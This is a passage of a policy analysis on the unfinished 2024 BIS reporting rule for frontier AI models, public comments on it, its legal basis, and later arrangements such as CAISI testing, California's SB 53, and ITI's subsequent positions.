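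Under the proposed rule, BIS would have learned about models almost entirely from the companies that built them. Chaudhry worried that a company might mislead BIS deliberately, or choose the interpretation of its results that suited its plans. The company's researchers would usually be the first to notice a dangerous ability, but might fear reprisals if they raised it internally. He therefore proposed a confidential channel for them to report directly to BIS.

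Palisade Research proposed a more specific version of the same idea, in which companies would have to tell their employees about the channel and affirm to BIS that nondisclosure agreements would not stop anyone from using it. Palisade thought the law should ideally protect employees from retaliation too, but that an anonymous channel would be valuable even without that. IAPS also wanted to let third parties report voluntarily, and saw a role for outside evaluators and civil society groups.

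Palisade also proposed that BIS interview employees from different teams every quarter to draw on a wide range of knowledge. BIS probably had the legal power to do this, since Section 705 already allows the government to take sworn testimony and inspect records and premises. It is less clear that BIS could have protected employees from retaliation. The powers it cited concern gathering information, not employment, so Congress might have had to provide that protection. Palisade also suggested that employees write to the same email address as their employers, which seems unwise because email is a poor way to stay anonymous.

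A channel for employees would have created some problems for companies, because an employee might misunderstand a test result or send BIS trade secrets unrelated to safety. BIS would have had to treat such messages as leads to check and protect them as carefully as the official reports. That seems manageable with no more than 15 companies to cover.

Chaudhry also wanted the reports to give BIS anonymized profiles of the people who test the models, including their field, experience, type of employer and any conflicts of interest. He worried that a test by people who know little about biology could make a model look safer than it is. But in a field with few specialists, such a profile might be enough to identify someone. SIIA cautioned BIS against expecting too much of external evaluators. It considered their work highly valuable for assessing risks, but said they were not typically in a position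 to decide whether a model was suitable for release.

Chaudhry wanted BIS to receive all the raw results of red-team tests, even the anomalous ones that companies sometimes discard as one-off events. This was the sharpest conflict with the industry's wish to limit data collection. But the raw output of a biological weapons test could contain the instructions that the test was meant to keep from people who would misuse them. Where companies could not share raw data, he would accept the range and distribution of the results. BIS could also have used its power to inspect records to examine the raw data at the company's offices, taking away only its conclusions.

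## What became of the rule, and what ITI has said since

BIS never finished the rule. It stopped taking comments on October 11, 2024, which left a little over three months to write a final version before the presidency changed hands. In December, BIS still seemed to intend to finish it. The Commerce Department's fall regulatory agenda listed the rule at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), meaning BIS expected its next step to be a binding regulation.

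President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, and told agencies to hold back new rules until his appointees had reviewed them. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which started a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate, any of those actions that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The reviewers' decision on the reporting rule is unknown. Because the rule was only proposed, it never required any company to send BIS quarterly notifications.

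### Whether BIS withdrew the rule

Revoking an order does not cancel the proposals made under it. An agency that drops a rule usually says so in the Federal Register or lists the rule as withdrawn in the Unified Agenda, the government's catalogue of rules in progress. BIS had done neither when the spring 2025 agenda came out that September. The agenda still listed the reporting rule at the final rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*.

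The rule's place on the agenda doesn't mean BIS was working on it, since agencies sometimes leave dormant rules there for years. But BIS had revised other entries. The proposal on cloud companies' customers, which ITI had objected to in April 2024, was at the final rule stage in the fall list and is missing from the spring one. BIS had also added an entry for rescinding a different Biden-era rule on AI, but not one for rescinding the reporting rule.

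There is less evidence on whether the 2026 agenda includes the rule. The White House published that agenda in early July and apparently plans only one this year, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three priorities for BIS, on chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the trade rules on the new agenda, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the reporting rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. But the firm also left the rule out of its 2025 summary, although the agenda certainly included it then.

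The rule is best described as unfinished. BIS had not withdrawn it as of the spring 2025 agenda, and there is no confirmation that it has done so since, though it may have quietly dropped the rule in 2026. BIS has shown no sign of planning to finish it.

### Two export measures that resemble it

Reports that the Commerce Department has rescinded or withdrawn an "AI rule" usually concern export rules. BIS published one of these, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 15, 2025. It extended license requirements for advanced AI chips to most of the world and also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It is easy to confuse with the reporting rule because both use that figure.

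BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, and it does not enforce the rule. But by mid-2026 it had not formally removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The reporting rule was never added to the Code.

The second measure is a draft that BIS sent to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew on March 13. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, linked the draft to BIS's plan to replace the diffusion rule. The draft would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Its withdrawal did not affect the reporting rule.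 The government's identification numbers are the surest way to tell the measures apart. The reporting rule is 0694-AJ55, and the planned replacement for the diffusion rule is 0694-AJ90.

### What legal power BIS still has

With Biden's order gone, BIS is no longer instructed to collect reports on AI. Its power to collect them came from the Defense Production Act, by way of Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012. The draft rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), cited the Act and both executive orders as its authority. If BIS deleted the reference to Biden's order, the Act and Obama's order would remain.

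Those two were enough for BIS's other surveys, including a recent one of the semiconductor industry that the law firm Steptoe mentioned in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The draft rule also contained its own thresholds and definitions, so none of its operative provisions depended on the order.

BIS could not simply publish the 2024 text as a final rule, however. It had justified the thresholds partly by citing the order, and the industry has changed a great deal since it collected comments. A court might well expect a new explanation and another round of comments. BIS could much more easily send AI developers a single mandatory survey, as it did in January 2024, because section 705 does not require a new regulation for that. But as of 2024, the section was due to expire on September 30, 2025, so any future use depends on Congress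 keeping it in force.

Nobody tested in court whether the section could support the reporting rule. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation thought it could not. Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst there, said in its press release that the rule would expand oversight into areas where the government "lacks clear authority". The foundation also objected that the reporting would be "ongoing and indefinite". It cited earlier uses of the Act for purposes unrelated to defense as evidence of a pattern of abuse, though Bullock had cited similar history in the rule's favor.

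That history doesn't prove much, because a president can use a law in a doubtful way for years before anyone sues. The harder question is whether BIS needs quarterly safety reports to administer a law about industrial capacity. BIS had a plausible case for requiring them for models that military suppliers use, but a weaker one for a chatbot with no military customers. The Center for AI Policy suggested that BIS mention critical infrastructure in the rule's background, as the Act does. That would have strengthened the case for the chatbot if power companies or hospitals relied on it.

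The center supported the rule but also urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, which was sensible advice in October 2024. The Supreme Court had ruled that June, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. An explicit law would have removed most of the foundation's legal objection. It would also have protected the reporting from a new president, who can revoke an executive order in a day but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

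### What does similar work now

Kimbrell wanted the government to collaborate with companies instead of relying on emergency powers. Federal policy has since moved in that direction, at least formally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it evaluate models before public release, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI first signed theirs in 2024 and have renegotiated them under Trump.

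On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the order calls for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement.

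California, by contrast, has a mandatory law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It uses the same training threshold as the BIS proposal. The table compares these arrangements with the three changes ITI asked BIS to make.

| Arrangement | Who is covered | How often companies report | How the information is protected |
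|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal (2024) | Anyone with a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Every quarter, with answers to BIS's questions | The Defense Production Act bars disclosure, with one exception |
| Federal testing (2026) | Developers that agree to take part | No quarterly schedule; access comes before a model's release | General laws on trade secrets, and whatever terms the parties agree |
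| SB 53 | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, plus reports of serious incidents | Reports to the state are exempt from its public records law |

SB 53 avoids several of the problems with BIS's definitions. It covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a weather model would not count. In totaling a model's training compute, it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the BIS draft did not clearly include or exclude. The law places no duties on anyone merely for owning a computing cluster.

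The regular reports are also much narrower. Every three months by default, as in BIS's schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Internal use matters because a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, if it ever does. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, which partly meets what the trade associations wanted from BIS.

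Under SB 53, a developer must also report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. MIRI and Palisade Research had wanted BIS to require prompt reports of unexpected developments in addition to the quarterly reports, though SB 53's deadlines apply to incidents and not to sudden decisions to train a model. The law also protects certain employees from retaliation if they report dangers, which BIS might not have had the power to do.

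SB 53 is a mixed result for the industry on confidentiality. The state can share the reports with other agencies and the federal government, although it has to consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, as well as information about each new frontier model when they release it, but they may redact sensitive details. BIS would have kept everything to itself, so a company that cares most about secrecy might have preferred the federal rule.

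The voluntary federal arrangements look closer to ITI's requests, since a company can decline to take part and has no quarterly form to fill in. But they are more intrusive for companies that do take part, because CAISI can test the model itself. That testing addresses much of Chaudhry's worry about relying on the companies' own accounts. However, the strict confidentiality rule in section 705(d) covers only information the government obtains under that section. Information that companies give CAISI voluntarily has the weaker protection of FOIA's exemption for confidential business information and the general law against officials disclosing trade secrets.

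It is also hard to judge how voluntary the system is. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic, which took its two most advanced models offline. The law firm ArentFox Schiff described the episode in *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) as an export directive from BIS that the department reversed within weeks. The models came back on July 1. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, and noted that OpenAI had also limited a release at the government's request. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

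None of ITI's requests would have helped Anthropic here, because they concerned what companies had to report, and the directive restricted what one company could offer. A published reporting rule would not have stopped BIS from issuing the directive either. Developers in 2026 have no public threshold that tells them when the department might step in, not even one like the 10^26 operations that some companies found too vague in 2024.

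None of these arrangements is known to replace the most distinctive parts of the BIS proposal, which were six months' notice of large training runs and a regular inventory of large computing clusters. CAISI sees a model around the time it is ready for release, and California learns about risks from models that already exist. To find out today who is planning a large training run, the government would mostly have to ask developers.

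### ITI's statements since October 2024

ITI turned to export controls soon after the consultation closed. In December 2024 it joined four other associations in a letter urging the Biden administration to reconsider its draft controls on AI and work with industry instead (TechNet, CCIA, ITI, SIA and SIIA, 2024). On January 7, 2025 ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, wrote to Commerce Secretary Raimondo about the coming diffusion rule. He warned against "rushing a consequential and complex rule to completion", as Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*. ITI said the rule would arbitrarily limit American companies' sales of computing systems abroad and hand the market to competitors.

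ITI asked the department to issue any such controls as a proposed rule, as BIS had done with the reporting rule four months earlier, so that the public could comment first. Instead, the department published the diffusion rule the following week, and the rule took effect before BIS had considered public comments. The letter is about exports, so it offers little evidence of ITI's view of reporting, but it suggests that ITI cared about procedure as well as substance.

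On February 6, 2025, the White House science office asked the public for ideas for the AI Action Plan, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* page. ITI submitted its comments in March. It praised the administration's commitment to light regulation and asked for a "holistic framework" that would support innovation and investment, MeriTalk reported. It also warned of "a tidal wave of state legislative activity" and wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. California enacted an AI law, SB 53, six months later. In October, ITI again asked for a coordinated federal framework, as Smith (2025) reported in *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*.

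A company facing different reporting duties in several states has a reasonable complaint. A federal rule like the one BIS proposed could have helped, but it would not have automatically overridden state laws. SB 53 lets California accept federal incident reports in place of state ones if the federal standards are at least equivalent. So far ITI has asked for a national framework but has not said publicly whether that framework should include regular reports on large models.

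ITI's clearest recent statement is Flynn's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026. Flynn called the June 2 executive order a "constructive, pro-innovation step". He described CAISI's assessments of frontier models as critical work and asked Congress to give it a statutory basis and more funding. So ITI wants the government to learn what the most advanced models can do, through a permanent federal body.

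Flynn also asked Congress for a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to lapse that September. The act protects companies from liability when they share information about software flaws and attacks. It also exempts that information from public records requests and largely prevents the government from using it to regulate the companies. This last protection goes further than anything in section 705, and it would have addressed the worry that BIS might base export controls on a developer's test results. Flynn also wanted more information sharing with the government to counter distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of another company's model.

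Flynn opposed a government mandate to track chips. The proposed Chip Security Act would make companies track the AI chips they export, and he said this would give foreign customers the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American technology. He accepted that companies sometimes have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are. In April 2024, ITI and its allies had raised a similar concern about the cloud proposal's effect on foreign trust. That concern would apply even more strongly to the chip registry that the Future of Life Institute had wanted from BIS.

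Flynn argued that Congress should leave the details of export controls to BIS and supported increasing the agency's budget by $215 million, or about 90%. BIS acted against Anthropic the next day. There is a good case for leaving details to an agency that understands the technology, but this also lets the agency act quickly and without much explanation. The trade associations had roughly the same worry about BIS's open-ended questions in 2024.

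Flynn did not mention the reporting rule. His testimony shows that ITI supports federal testing and the exchange of information with legal protections, and that it opposes at least one kind of compulsory tracking. Quarterly reports on training runs fall somewhere between these. In 2024 ITI asked BIS to change its proposed requirement for such reports, so it may have been willing to accept a milder version, but it has not said publicly since then whether it would.
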